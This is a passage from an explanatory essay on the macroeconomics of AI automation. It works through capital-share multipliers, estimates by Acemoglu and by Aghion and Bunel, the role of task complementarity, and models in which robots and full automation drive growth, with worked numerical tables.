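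The rate r sets the speed. Automation raises g* but reduces 1 − α', and the net effect is a lower r, because r also equals TFP growth plus (1 − α') times the sum of labour growth and depreciation. In the base case r is 5.3 percent a year at α = 1/3 and 1.9 percent at α = 0.9. The table starts from the base case and changes only α:

| New α | Years to close half the gap in K/Y | Growth at first | Growth after 20 years | Long-run growth |
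|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 14 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| 2/3 | 21 | 3.7% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 36 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 14.3% |

With α = 0.9, growth reaches 8.2 percent after 50 years and 11.4 percent after a century. The long-run rate is a poor guide to the next two decades because the gap between α = 2/3 and α = 0.9 is more than nine percentage points in the long run but only 1.6 points after twenty years. The recent rise in the American capital share is also weak evidence about the multiplier. Even if automation caused all of it, growth would have risen by about a quarter of a point (first row), which is hard to see in noisy data.

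In reality α would rise gradually, which would make growth even slower in the early years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively. The worked example gives growth of 4.1 percent at first and 5.4 percent after 15 years. The close match is partly luck, because the example assumes a sudden jump to α = 0.9 and leaves out the immediate gain, but the example shows that very extensive automation is compatible with single-digit growth for decades.

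The starting capital share, α, slightly affects how quickly growth approaches its long-run rate, even when the long-run rate doesn't depend on it. If machines take over 85 percent of the remaining human work, growth after twenty years is 5.8 percent with a starting α of one third and 5.5 percent with a starting α of 0.42.

### Why the saving rate cancels too

In this model, a country that saves more does not benefit sooner from automation, provided that it has always saved more and is on its steady path when automation begins.

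Capital growth depends on s·Y/K, which is investment as a fraction of the capital stock. On the old steady path this equals g + δ, or 8 percent in the base case, whatever the saving rate. The capital-output ratio is 3.75 in a country that saves 30 percent and 2.5 in one that saves 20 percent. The high saver invests more of its output but has more capital to maintain and expand, so both countries' capital stocks grow by 3 percent. After the jump in α, s·Y/K follows the same logistic curve in both countries, so output growth is also the same in both, although the high saver is richer throughout.

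If people respond to automation by raising the saving rate from 20 to 30 percent when α jumps to 0.9, investment immediately rises from 8 to 12 percent of the capital stock. Growth starts at 7.7 percent instead of 4.1 and reaches 9.2 percent after twenty years instead of 5.8, but long-run growth is still 14.3 percent. With α at one third, the same increase in saving would raise growth only from 3 to 4.3 percent, and this gain would fade much faster.

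A forecaster can get the saving rate wrong by several points and still get the growth path right, as long as the rest of the calibration is consistent. It is harder to know how much saving would respond to higher returns on capital. Depreciation does affect the growth path, but it matters less. If the depreciation rate were 10 percent a year instead of 5, growth after twenty years would be 6.7 percent.

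### The one-off gain from cheaper tasks

The examples so far leave out the most familiar benefit of automation, that a machine may do a job more cheaply than a person. Because spending shares are fixed, the economy gets 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much of a task when its cost falls by 30 percent. The effect on total output is the task's share of spending multiplied by the logarithm of 1.43, which is 0.36. If machines take over 5 percent of all work, output rises by about 1.8 percent when the saving is 30 percent, but by only about 0.15 percent when the saving is 3 percent.

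α rises by 0.05 in both cases, and the increase in long-run growth is also the same. The capital share shows how much work machines do, but not how much cheaper they are than the people they replaced.

Latham-Proença isolates this gain by differentiating the production function. The gain equals the fraction of tasks that moves to machines, times the logarithm of the ratio of machine output per automated task to worker output per human task. Because tasks of equal importance receive equal spending, that ratio is also the cost of having a worker do a task divided by the cost of having a machine do it. Aghion and colleagues state the corresponding condition in quantities: automation raises output only if capital per automated task exceeds labour per human task.

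If machine costs fall gradually and firms switch as soon as machines become slightly cheaper than workers, the immediate gain from each switch is close to zero. Output then rises mainly because machines keep getting cheaper after the switch. The immediate gain is large only if machines are already much cheaper than workers when firms adopt them, perhaps because the technology arrived suddenly or because regulation or habit delayed its use.

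A one-off gain in output also speeds up the transition. Suppose the jump from α = 1/3 to 0.9 immediately raises output by 20 percent, which would require an average cost saving of about 27 percent on the tasks that machines take over. Investment also rises by 20 percent, and growth after the jump starts at 5.6 percent instead of 4.1. This puts the economy about 17 years ahead on the logistic curve but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

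### From cost savings to GDP: Acemoglu's estimate and the reply

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known estimate of the one-off gain from AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which he first circulated in 2024. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one activity raises aggregate productivity by the saving times that activity's share of GDP. His estimate therefore needs only the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI will affect and the average saving on those tasks.

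In the first draft of his paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.71 percent over ten years. He later lowered this to 0.66 percent, after revising labour's share of costs in the affected tasks from 0.57 to 0.535. The lower figure adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

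Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain about ten times larger:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Part of those tasks where using AI will pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 0.535 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

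Almost none of the disagreement comes from the labour share, and therefore from the capital share. Differing estimates of exposure alone account for a factor of three. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study of which job tasks language models could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel used a study based on the abilities that jobs require, and assumed that the share of exposed tasks would be similar to their share of GDP. That assumption is fairly loose, and another task-based study they cite found 18.5 percent, close to Acemoglu's number.

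Aghion and Bunel are more convincing about how many tasks will be profitable to automate. The 23 percent figure comes from a study of computer vision, which found that American firms could profitably automate that fraction of visual tasks at the costs of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel instead use an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the profitable fraction to about half within a decade. This change alone would raise Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66 percent to 1.4 percent.

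Both estimates of the saving in labour costs came from a few early experiments. Aghion and Bunel averaged the gains for programmers (about 56 percent), analysts (40 percent) and customer service staff (25 percent). Acemoglu left out the programmers because their task was so narrowly defined. Using the lowest and highest values they considered plausible for each input, Aghion and Bunel estimated between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year.

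All of these experiments tested the AI assistants of the early 2020s. Latham-Proença cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months. Acemoglu's number is therefore better read as the value of the AI that existed when he wrote than as a forecast for a decade of rapid improvement. Acemoglu disagrees, and he argues in his paper that the early experiments exaggerate the gains because they cover tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. In June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, he still expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 percent over ten years, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. He thought much larger gains would require something close to artificial general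 intelligence.

So far AI has had little effect on the economy as a whole. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve and attributed the recent pickup in American productivity to factors that predate generative AI. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so the small effect doesn't show how much AI would save firms that used it fully.

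The capital share determines how much a TFP gain eventually raises GDP. Once capital has fully adjusted, GDP is higher by 1/(1 − α) times the TFP gain, so at α = 1/3 a gain of 0.66 percent becomes 1 percent. This adjustment is slow, so if the saving rate stays constant and the TFP gain arrives evenly over ten years, GDP is only about 0.73 percent higher at the end of the decade. Lichtenberg reports Acemoglu's GDP figure as 1 to 1.5 percent. GDP would reach the upper end only if investment rose faster than output.

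Investment can matter as much as the cost saving. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, by 2030 AI performs 12 percent of the tasks workers do now and cuts the cost of those tasks by 0.45 log points, or 36 percent. TFP rises by about 3 percent whether AI replaces workers or only assists them, because the TFP formula depends only on the cost saving. GDP rises by 8.3 percent. It would rise by about 5 percent if the capital-output ratio stayed constant, but higher returns attract enough investment to make the capital stock about 14 percent larger.

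Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect on productivity growth from two earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. They expect AI to have a similar effect. This method avoids guessing at each input, but it assumes that AI will resemble two technologies chosen because they were successful.

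In both of their estimates, the boost from automating goods and services ends once the whole economy has adopted AI, whereas the boost from the Cobb–Douglas multiplier is permanent. If machines completely took over 4.6 percent of human work (19.9 percent times 23 percent), growth per person would eventually rise from 2 to 2.1 percent and stay there. That is a larger annual effect than Acemoglu's one-off gain, though it would take decades to appear in full. For Aghion and Bunel's 30 percent of tasks, growth would eventually reach 2.9 percent. The experiments behind both estimates can't support these permanent gains, because they measured how much AI helped people who were still doing the work, which doesn't change α.

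## When tasks are complements: why the capital share can stay near one third

Capital's share of income stayed fairly stable while machines took over task after task. Aghion and colleagues explain this by treating tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution between them, σ, below one. Machines can then eventually do nearly all tasks while their owners still receive only about a third of income.

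The idea comes from the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of GDP. Farming became far more productive, but people didn't eat much more, so food got cheap and spending moved to services that are harder to improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Complementary tasks can keep the capital share stable without new tasks, but Aghion and colleagues also mention a different explanation, from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in which people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones.

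### Two forces on the capital share

Output in the model depends on a continuous range of tasks:

Y = A · (average of Xᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and a task that hardly gets done is a weak link that limits total output, however much the economy produces of everything else. One unit of labor or capital produces one unit of a task, as in the simplified version of Zeira's model.

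Suppose machines do a fraction β of the tasks. Capital is spread evenly over those tasks and labour evenly over the rest. Under competition, the two income shares are then in the ratio:

capital share / labour share = (β / (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

At σ = 1 the second term drops out and the capital share equals β, as in Cobb–Douglas. When σ is below one, the exponent on K/L is negative, so more capital per worker lowers the capital share.

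Suppose σ = 0.5, each worker has two units of capital, and machines do half of all tasks. The capital share is then one third. If machines take over another tenth of all tasks, the share rises to 53 percent. If capital per worker then grows from 2 units to 4.5, the share falls back to one third, although machines still do 60 percent of the tasks.

The capital share falls because automated tasks become cheaper relative to human ones. When capital per worker grows by 10 percent, the economy produces 10 percent more of each automated task and no more of the human ones. At σ = 0.5, buyers take the extra output only if the relative price of automated tasks falls by 17 percent. Selling 10 percent more at a 17 percent lower price reduces the revenue from automated tasks, which goes to the owners of capital, by about 9 percent relative to what human tasks earn.

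Automation spreads the existing capital over more tasks, leaving less for each, and concentrates the existing workers on fewer tasks, leaving more for each. When tasks are complements, this has the same effect as making workers more productive and capital less productive. Automation therefore acts like the labour-augmenting progress of the Cobb–Douglas section, and it can keep output growing even if A never changes.

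### One third as a result

In their first simulation, Aghion and colleagues hold A and the number of workers constant, start with no automated tasks, and let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. This automation is fast enough to produce long-run growth of 2 percent a year, and the fraction of tasks that are automated approaches 100 percent. The capital share starts at zero, rises gradually and levels off at around one third, so workers keep about two thirds of income even as they perform a shrinking fraction of tasks.

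Long-run growth equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, so when σ = 0.5, 2 percent growth requires machines to take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, machines do 63 percent of all tasks after a century and 95 percent after three centuries. Each remaining human task gets 1 percent more labour every year because the same workforce is spread over fewer tasks. But total output grows by 2 percent a year, so these tasks become scarcer relative to output and their price rises by 2 percent a year. Spending on each one therefore grows by 3 percent a year, one point faster than GDP. The number of human tasks falls by 1 percent a year, which offsets the extra point and keeps labour's total share constant.

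The capital share settles at:

limiting capital share = (K/Y)^((σ − 1)/σ), with K/Y = s / (g + δ)

With a saving rate of 20 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and growth of 2 percent, K/Y is 2.86. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the capital share is 1/2.86, or 0.35. The next table is a worked example that varies σ and the saving rate:

| σ | Capital share, saving rate 20% | Capital share, saving rate 30% |
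|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 54% |

The one-third capital share is now a result of the other parameters instead of an input, and changing them can easily move it away from one third. More saving lowers the share because extra capital makes automated tasks cheaper. Faster growth raises it (to 40 percent at σ = 0.5 if g is 3 percent) because capital then has less time to accumulate relative to output.

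The formula also assumes a value for machine productivity, q, which is the yearly output per unit of capital in an economy without workers. If one unit of capital can produce one unit of any task and A is set to one, then q is one, and such an economy would produce output equal to its whole capital stock every year. For other values of q, the limiting share is (q · K/Y)^((σ − 1)/σ). Halving q at σ = 0.5 would double the share from 35 to 70 percent. A share of one third can result from σ = 0.3 and q = 0.56, or from σ = 0.6 and q = 1.8, so the simulation's closeness to today's share is not much evidence for its parameter values.

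### When the share goes to one instead

The capital share levels off below 100 percent only if automation isn't too fast relative to investment. Aghion and colleagues credit the economist Pascual Restrepo with working this out.

The limiting formula gives a capital share below one only if q · K/Y is greater than one, which requires growth below s·q − δ. With q = 1 and the saving and depreciation rates above, this limit is 15 percent a year. At σ = 0.5, growth is twice the automation rate, so machines would have to take over more than 7.5 percent of the remaining tasks every year to exceed it. Beyond that pace, automation spreads capital over new tasks faster than saving can replenish it. Capital becomes the scarce input, the capital share goes to one, and growth settles at s·q − δ because output becomes proportional to the capital stock.

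The boundary also depends on q. With q = 0.5, it falls to 5 percent growth, or an automation rate of 2.5 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate in American private business has averaged 1.7 percent since 1950, so automation would not have to speed up enormously for an economy with such machines to cross the boundary.

Aghion and colleagues take the pace of automation as given, and they admit that economists don't know enough about how automation happens to say which of the two forces will be stronger. Models that explain the pace can give different results. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data drives the spread of automation, and the capital share converges to one even when tasks are complements, because automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect.

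### A constant share with accelerating growth

Automation is the only technical progress in the first simulation, which is hard to believe because people also build better machines. In a second simulation, Aghion and colleagues let A grow by 2 percent a year and set automation at the pace that keeps the capital share constant for 150 years. Growth rises, and it rises faster over time.

With a constant share and a fixed workforce, output growth works out as:

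growth of output = growth of A + β × growth of capital

The weight on capital growth is β, the fraction of tasks that machines do, rather than the capital share, because output also grows as plentiful capital takes over tasks from scarce workers. If capital and output grew at the same rate, that rate would be 2/(1 − β) percent, which is 4 percent when machines do half the tasks and 10 percent when they do 80 percent. Actual growth lags behind these rates because capital takes time to build up.

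The factor 1/(1 − β) is the Cobb–Douglas multiplier with β in place of α. When σ is below one, we can no longer infer β from income shares. The capital share could stay at one third for a century while β rose from 50 to 90 percent, and someone looking only at income shares would not foresee the acceleration. A flat capital share is therefore weak evidence that automation has stalled.

The path requires automation to slow at just the right rate, which Aghion and colleagues call a knife-edge condition. After year 150, they switch off further automation. By the model's equations, machines then keep improving at the tasks they already do, those tasks get cheaper, the capital share declines towards zero, and growth falls back towards 2 percent.

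A third simulation alternates between thirty years of automation and thirty years without any, while A grows by 0.4 percent a year. It can produce a period with a high capital share and slow growth, which at least superficially resembles the recent United States. But the thirty-year intervals are arbitrary, and small changes to the numbers can change whether the capital share later rises or falls.

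### More automation against better machines

Benjamin Jones, who built that model with two coauthors, later developed the idea of better machines with Xiaojie Liu. In their 2024 paper, as Charles Jones and Tonetti describe it, two forces act on the capital share. Automation raises the share by giving machines more tasks, and better machines lower it by making the tasks they already do cheaper. If the two offset each other, growth and the capital share can both be steady even when automation is far from complete.

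Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do half of all tasks and output grows by 2 percent a year. Keeping the capital share constant then requires machines to take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year and to get 2 percent better at the tasks they do. Once machines do 80 percent of tasks, they need to improve by only 0.5 percent a year. If they kept improving by 2 percent, the capital share would start to fall unless automation sped up.

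Nothing in that arithmetic makes the two rates match. Jones and Liu partly solve this by making automation itself a result of innovation, so that its pace is no longer arbitrary. They also use industry data to estimate how much automation there has been and how much machines have improved. They find that machines in manufacturing have hardly become more productive at a given task since 1960. This is surprising for a period that includes the arrival of industrial robots, and it depends on assuming that automation and better machines are the only sources of productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti allow for other sources and find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers did.

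Jones and Tonetti's model has three possible long-run outcomes for the capital share. If people must always do some fixed set of tasks, the share eventually falls to zero, because machines make everything else almost free. If machines can take over every task within a finite time, the share rises to one. In the intermediate case, the fraction of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and the share settles at about 36 percent.

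That last figure is mostly not independent support for one third, because Jones and Tonetti chose the numbers that describe how hard each task is to automate so that the model would match American capital shares between 1950 and 2023. Unlike in the earlier model, the long-run share doesn't depend on the saving rate, because firms automate a task whenever machines become the cheaper way to do it. More saving makes capital cheaper, which leads firms to automate more tasks, and the added automation offsets the effect of saving on the share.

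### What unlimited productivity in some tasks is worth

The same complementarity that holds down the capital share also limits how much an economy gains from automating part of its work. Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which machines can do some tasks in unlimited quantities while the output of all other tasks stays the same.

When σ is below one, the unlimited tasks simply stop being a constraint, and output is whatever the remaining tasks allow. If the unlimited tasks accounted for a share x of GDP beforehand, output is multiplied by:

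(1 / (1 − x))^(σ / (1 − σ))

For small x, the gain is about σ/(1 − σ) times x. They apply the formula to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP, and to cognitive work, which they take to be half of labour's two thirds:

| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (one third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
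| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The paper gives 18 percent for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but its formula gives 19. At σ = 1 the gain is infinite even for software, because unlimited amounts of one task can then make up for a shortage of any other. Jones and Tonetti treat this as a reason to reject σ = 1, and it is a fairly persuasive one, because it is implausible that unlimited software would produce unlimited food.

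The 18 percent figure is calculated as if the people who used to do the cognitive work do nothing afterwards. In practice, many would move to the tasks that still need people. If all of them moved and did the other work as well as the people already there, labour in the remaining human tasks would double. In a worked example with capital held fixed, GDP would then rise by 48 percent instead of 19 at σ = 0.3, and by 100 percent instead of 50 at σ = 0.5. These are upper limits for the effect of moving workers, since a former accountant may not make a good electrician. Extra investment would add further gains, so the published figure is better read as the gain before workers move or investment increases.

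The formula also shows how much of the benefit comes from the last few tasks. At σ = 0.3, unlimited productivity in half of GDP raises output by 35 percent. Covering 90 percent of GDP multiplies output by 2.7, and covering 99 percent multiplies it by 7.2. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) makes the same point about research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

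### What the evidence says about σ

The limiting capital share and the static gain both depend heavily on σ, the elasticity between tasks, but nearly all the estimates are of the elasticity between capital and labour.

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is the percentage rise in capital per worker when wages rise by one percent relative to the rental price of capital. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of it from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to one to make Cobb–Douglas look reasonable. They then checked for publication bias. If researchers prefer to publish statistically significant positive results, imprecise studies will on average report larger elasticities than precise ones, because an imprecise estimate has to be large to be significant. Correcting for this pattern reduced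 the average to 0.5.

Giving more weight to better methods lowered the estimate further, to 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6 on the 95 percent confidence interval. Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that "better" is partly a matter of taste, but getting to 0.3 requires only two judgements: that comparisons between industries are more reliable than comparisons between countries, and that a study should use information about how firms respond to the cost of capital, not just to wages. Both seem reasonable. Gechert and colleagues say the literature "emphatically rejects" Cobb–Douglas, and on this evidence they are right, at least for capital and labour.

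The measured elasticity between capital and labour is at least as large as the task elasticity σ. When wages rise, buyers shift towards tasks that machines already do, and σ measures how readily they do this. Firms also give machines some tasks that people used to do. Both responses raise capital per worker, so the measured elasticity includes both. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the published estimates as an upper bound on σ. They cite 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues, 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021), and 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025), and they choose σ = 0.3 for their own model. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about their work, cites a value of 0.2, which would cut the static gain from unlimited cognitive work to 11 percent.

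Computers provide a more direct test. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000. We would expect this if σ is below one, since computing power became cheaper faster than people found uses for it. But the share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper. New uses evidently outweighed falling prices for a while, so the later fall doesn't give a precise value for σ.

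Some recent models still assume that machines replace people easily. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) sets the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour at 2. At that value, 10 percent more AI capital raises AI's share of the income it splits with labour by about 4 percent. With the same starting share and an elasticity of 0.5, AI's share would fall by about 8 percent. The value of 2 is an assumption, and AI may replace workers more easily than past machines did, but anyone who uses that value should explain why they expect AI to differ so much from the machines in the published estimates.

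Barnett (2025) argued that AI could raise output enormously because remote and non-remote work are easy to substitute for each other. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that an elasticity measured across the whole economy today, however precisely, can't show whether a bottleneck exists. Suppose 5 percent of GDP comes from an essential task that is hard to replace (σ = 0.5), and the rest from tasks that substitute perfectly for one another. Doubling the output of the 95 percent would raise GDP by 90 percent, nearly as much as if there were no bottleneck, and an economist with ordinary data would probably not notice the difference. Yet even unlimited output of the 95 percent could raise GDP only twentyfold.

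The evidence therefore gives good support for a σ below one, but less for any particular value. A σ below one rules out unlimited gains from automating a few tasks. For values between 0.3 and 0.6, however, the limiting capital share ranges from 9 to 50 percent with q = 1, and the static gain from unlimited cognitive work ranges from 19 to 84 percent.

Bayesian Investor thinks the debate over σ mostly doesn't matter. He expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, including physical ones, and says σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links aren't human labour. His date relies on extending a trend in software tasks to robots, which is a big leap. His claim about σ is right for income shares, since workers' share is zero if machines do everything. It is less right for growth, because he expects limits such as energy to remain, and if energy is hard to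 replace, a low σ will hold back even a fully automated economy.

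## Full automation: how much machines produce without workers

Once machines can do every task, labour drops out of the production function and output is proportional to capital:

Y = qK

Here q is machine productivity, which Trammell and Korinek describe as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If q is 0.4, a machine worth $100,000 produces $40,000 of goods a year. That output could pay for a second machine in two and a half years if the first never wore out and its owner consumed nothing.

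The economy still adds sY to its capital each year and loses δK. With Y = qK, capital grows at the rate sq − δ, and so does output:

g = sq − δ

Today's capital share, α, does not appear in this equation. Capital produces everything, so its share of income is one by construction. Returns to capital no longer diminish, so growth stays at sq − δ instead of drifting back to a rate set by technology and population. A higher saving rate therefore raises growth permanently. At the base case's saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation rate of 5 percent, each extra 0.1 of q adds two percentage points to annual growth, so growth is 5 percent when q is 0.5 and 15 percent when q is 1.

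If people keep working alongside machines that could replace them, output is qK plus what the workers add, and the workers' share of income falls towards zero as capital accumulates.

Better technology raises q. If q started at 0.4 and rose by 1.33 percent a year, the base case's rate of TFP growth, output would grow by 4.3 percent a year at first, 6.8 percent after twenty years and about 12 percent after fifty. Growth would be explosive in the theoretical sense, since its rate would rise without limit, but it would build up slowly. The examples below hold q constant because its level has to be chosen first. No statistical agency measures q, since all of today's capital works alongside people.

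### Two values from today's economy

The easiest choice is today's output per unit of capital, 0.4. It gives growth of 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent, the same rate as before automation. This is circular, because the 0.4 was calculated from that growth rate by dividing g + δ by s. Starting from total growth of 1.8 percent would give 0.34 instead, and growth after automation would again be 1.8 percent. Using today's value therefore assumes that full automation leaves the growth rate unchanged, although the economy no longer needs population growth or new technology to sustain it.

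Another candidate is today's marginal return on capital, 0.133, which is what one more unit of capital adds when the number of workers stays the same. Growth then comes out at −2.3 percent. Machines would wear out faster than the economy replaced them, because capital can sustain growth by itself only if q exceeds δ/s, which is 0.25. Raising α to 0.42 lifts the marginal return to 0.168 and growth to −1.6 percent, still well short. The capital share would have to exceed 62.5 percent for the marginal return to reach the threshold. (The economy wouldn't actually shrink. People would keep working, and growth would go on depending on them and on technical progress.)

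Which of the two values is right depends on how much capital it takes to replace workers. Suppose machines cost as much to rent as the workers they replace cost to employ. In the base case workers receive twice as much income as capital does, so replacing all of them takes new capital worth twice the existing stock. The economy would then need capital worth 7.5 years of output instead of 2.5, and q would be 1/7.5, or 0.133, which is the marginal return. The average, 0.4, is right if replacing the workforce takes no extra capital.

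Let c be the cost of machine labour as a fraction of the cost of human labour, at today's wages and returns. If the economy keeps using labour and equipment in today's proportions, q = 0.4/(1 + 2c), which exceeds 0.25 once c falls below 30 percent. With α at 0.42, the cut-off is 43 percent. In both cases, growth without workers is possible only if the machines that do the whole workforce's job are worth no more than 1.5 years of output.

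### Robots that replace workers one for one

Firms wouldn't keep today's proportions if machine labour became cheap. They would use more of it with each piece of equipment, which raises q. Trammell and Korinek capture this by letting the economy turn its capital into either ordinary equipment or robot workers:

Y = A · (equipment)^α · (workers + θ × robot capital)^(1−α)

Here θ is the number of workers that one unit of robot capital can replace, so a robot worker costs 1/θ. Investors put money into whichever use pays more until both earn the same return. Once robots greatly outnumber people, this puts a fraction α of capital into equipment and 1 − α into robots. Substituting those fractions gives:

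q = A · α^α · (1 − α)^(1−α) · θ^(1−α)

The factor α^α(1 − α)^(1−α) falls only from 0.53 to 0.51 as the capital share rises from one third to 0.42. The cost of a robot matters much more. Halving it raises q by 59 percent at α = 1/3 and by 49 percent at α = 0.42.

Klaus Prettner published a version of the Solow model with robot capital in 2019, but the idea is older. Robin Hanson added machine workers to human ones in 2001, and Trammell and Korinek credit him and a 2023 paper by Sasaki with inspiring their version. Steigum (2011), in *Robotics and Growth*, added robots to a growth model and found that the economy either settles down or keeps growing indefinitely. Prettner's paper is also a poor source for the formula. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, objected that it lets the two kinds of capital earn different returns, although savers would abandon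 the worse investment. Making the returns equal gives the factor of 0.53. Heer and Irmen also calculated that the model greatly overstates how far the American labour share fell over the previous fifty years.

To put numbers on q, we can choose A to match the base case and again express the robot's cost as a fraction c of a worker's. Allowing any elasticity of substitution σ between equipment and labour, the result is:

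q = today's marginal return / [α + (1 − α) · c^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0 this is the fixed-proportions formula, and as σ approaches one it becomes the Cobb–Douglas formula. This worked example gives annual growth with 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation:

| Robot's cost relative to a worker's | σ = 0, α = 1/3 | σ = 0.5, α = 1/3 | Cobb–Douglas, α = 1/3 | Cobb–Douglas, α = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
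| 100% | −2.3% | −2.3% | −2.3% | −1.6% |
| 50% | −1.0% | −0.9% | −0.8% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 6.5% | 14.6% | 14.1% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 11.7% | 52% | 44% |
| Free | 3.0% | 19.0% | unlimited | unlimited |

The last two columns differ little until robots are almost free, so today's capital share hardly matters if we know the relative cost of a robot. It matters more if we know the robot's price instead. A robot that costs three months of the average worker's output gives 14.6 percent growth at α = 1/3 but only 10.4 percent at α = 0.42, because a higher capital share means lower wages and a higher return on capital, so the same robot saves less.

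The elasticity makes a much bigger difference. Equipment and labour remain complements when robots do the labour, so a factory with a million free robots still needs furnaces and lathes. At σ = 0.5, free robots raise q only to 1.2. At σ = 0.3, Gechert and colleagues' preferred estimate, they raise it only to 0.64, and growth can't exceed 7.8 percent. The Cobb–Douglas columns therefore probably overstate the effect of very cheap robots, though the published elasticities come from modest changes in wages and are weak evidence about labour that costs a hundredth as much.

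In the base case, a robot worker breaks even when its price falls below five years of output per worker. Output per worker and wages rise every year, so even a robot that never improves or gets cheaper eventually becomes worth buying. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably happen at some point if machines can do all work at any finite cost. But it may not bring fast growth right away. At break-even, q is only 0.133, and if the price of robots never fell, TFP growth of 1.33 percent a year would take 47 years to raise q to 0.25.

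### An estimate from input–output tables

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to measuring q. It uses American input–output tables for 398 industries and data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. From these it calculates the fastest rate at which an automated economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The technique goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann.

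The central estimate is a doubling time of about a year. At 5 percent depreciation, that implies a q of roughly 0.75 and, with the base case's saving rate, growth of about 10 percent. If robots and computing power cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises to just over two years, q falls to slightly under 0.4, and growth falls to a little less than 3 percent. The conversion is rough because the published rates describe an economy that makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings, and one that consumed 80 percent of its output would need a different mix.

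The tables fix the proportions in which each industry uses its inputs, as in the σ = 0 column above, so making labour entirely free raises growth only slightly above the central estimate. The level of q is higher than 0.4 because production shifts away from services and consumer goods.

The central case assumes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000. Working nearly around the clock, it would do about $260,000 of work a year, valued at $30 an hour. Its computing hardware would cost about $14,000 more, assuming a quadrillion calculations a second can match a human brain. At the base case's gross return of 13.3 percent, renting both would cost about 2 percent of what people would charge for the same hours, or about 5 percent if the equipment lasted only five years. In the table, a cost of 5 percent gives growth between 2.3 and 14.6 percent, depending on σ.

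These prices are for robots that nobody can yet buy. Current humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and, according to the same post, may lack the necessary dexterity and intelligence. A reader objected that chip factories take so long to build that they could limit the expansion. The author replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital required, but had not examined them in detail.

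### Machines that make machines

All these values of q assume that machines can produce more machines without human help. In a model by Mookherjee and Ray, which Trammell and Korinek review, robots can do any job in ordinary production, but making robots may still need people. If so, human labour in the robot factories becomes the scarce input, output levels off, and workers' share of income rises towards 100 percent. Capital alone can drive growth only if a robot working in a robot factory adds more robot labour than it uses up. An economy that had automated almost everything except robot production could therefore resemble today's economy much more than it resembles Y = qK.

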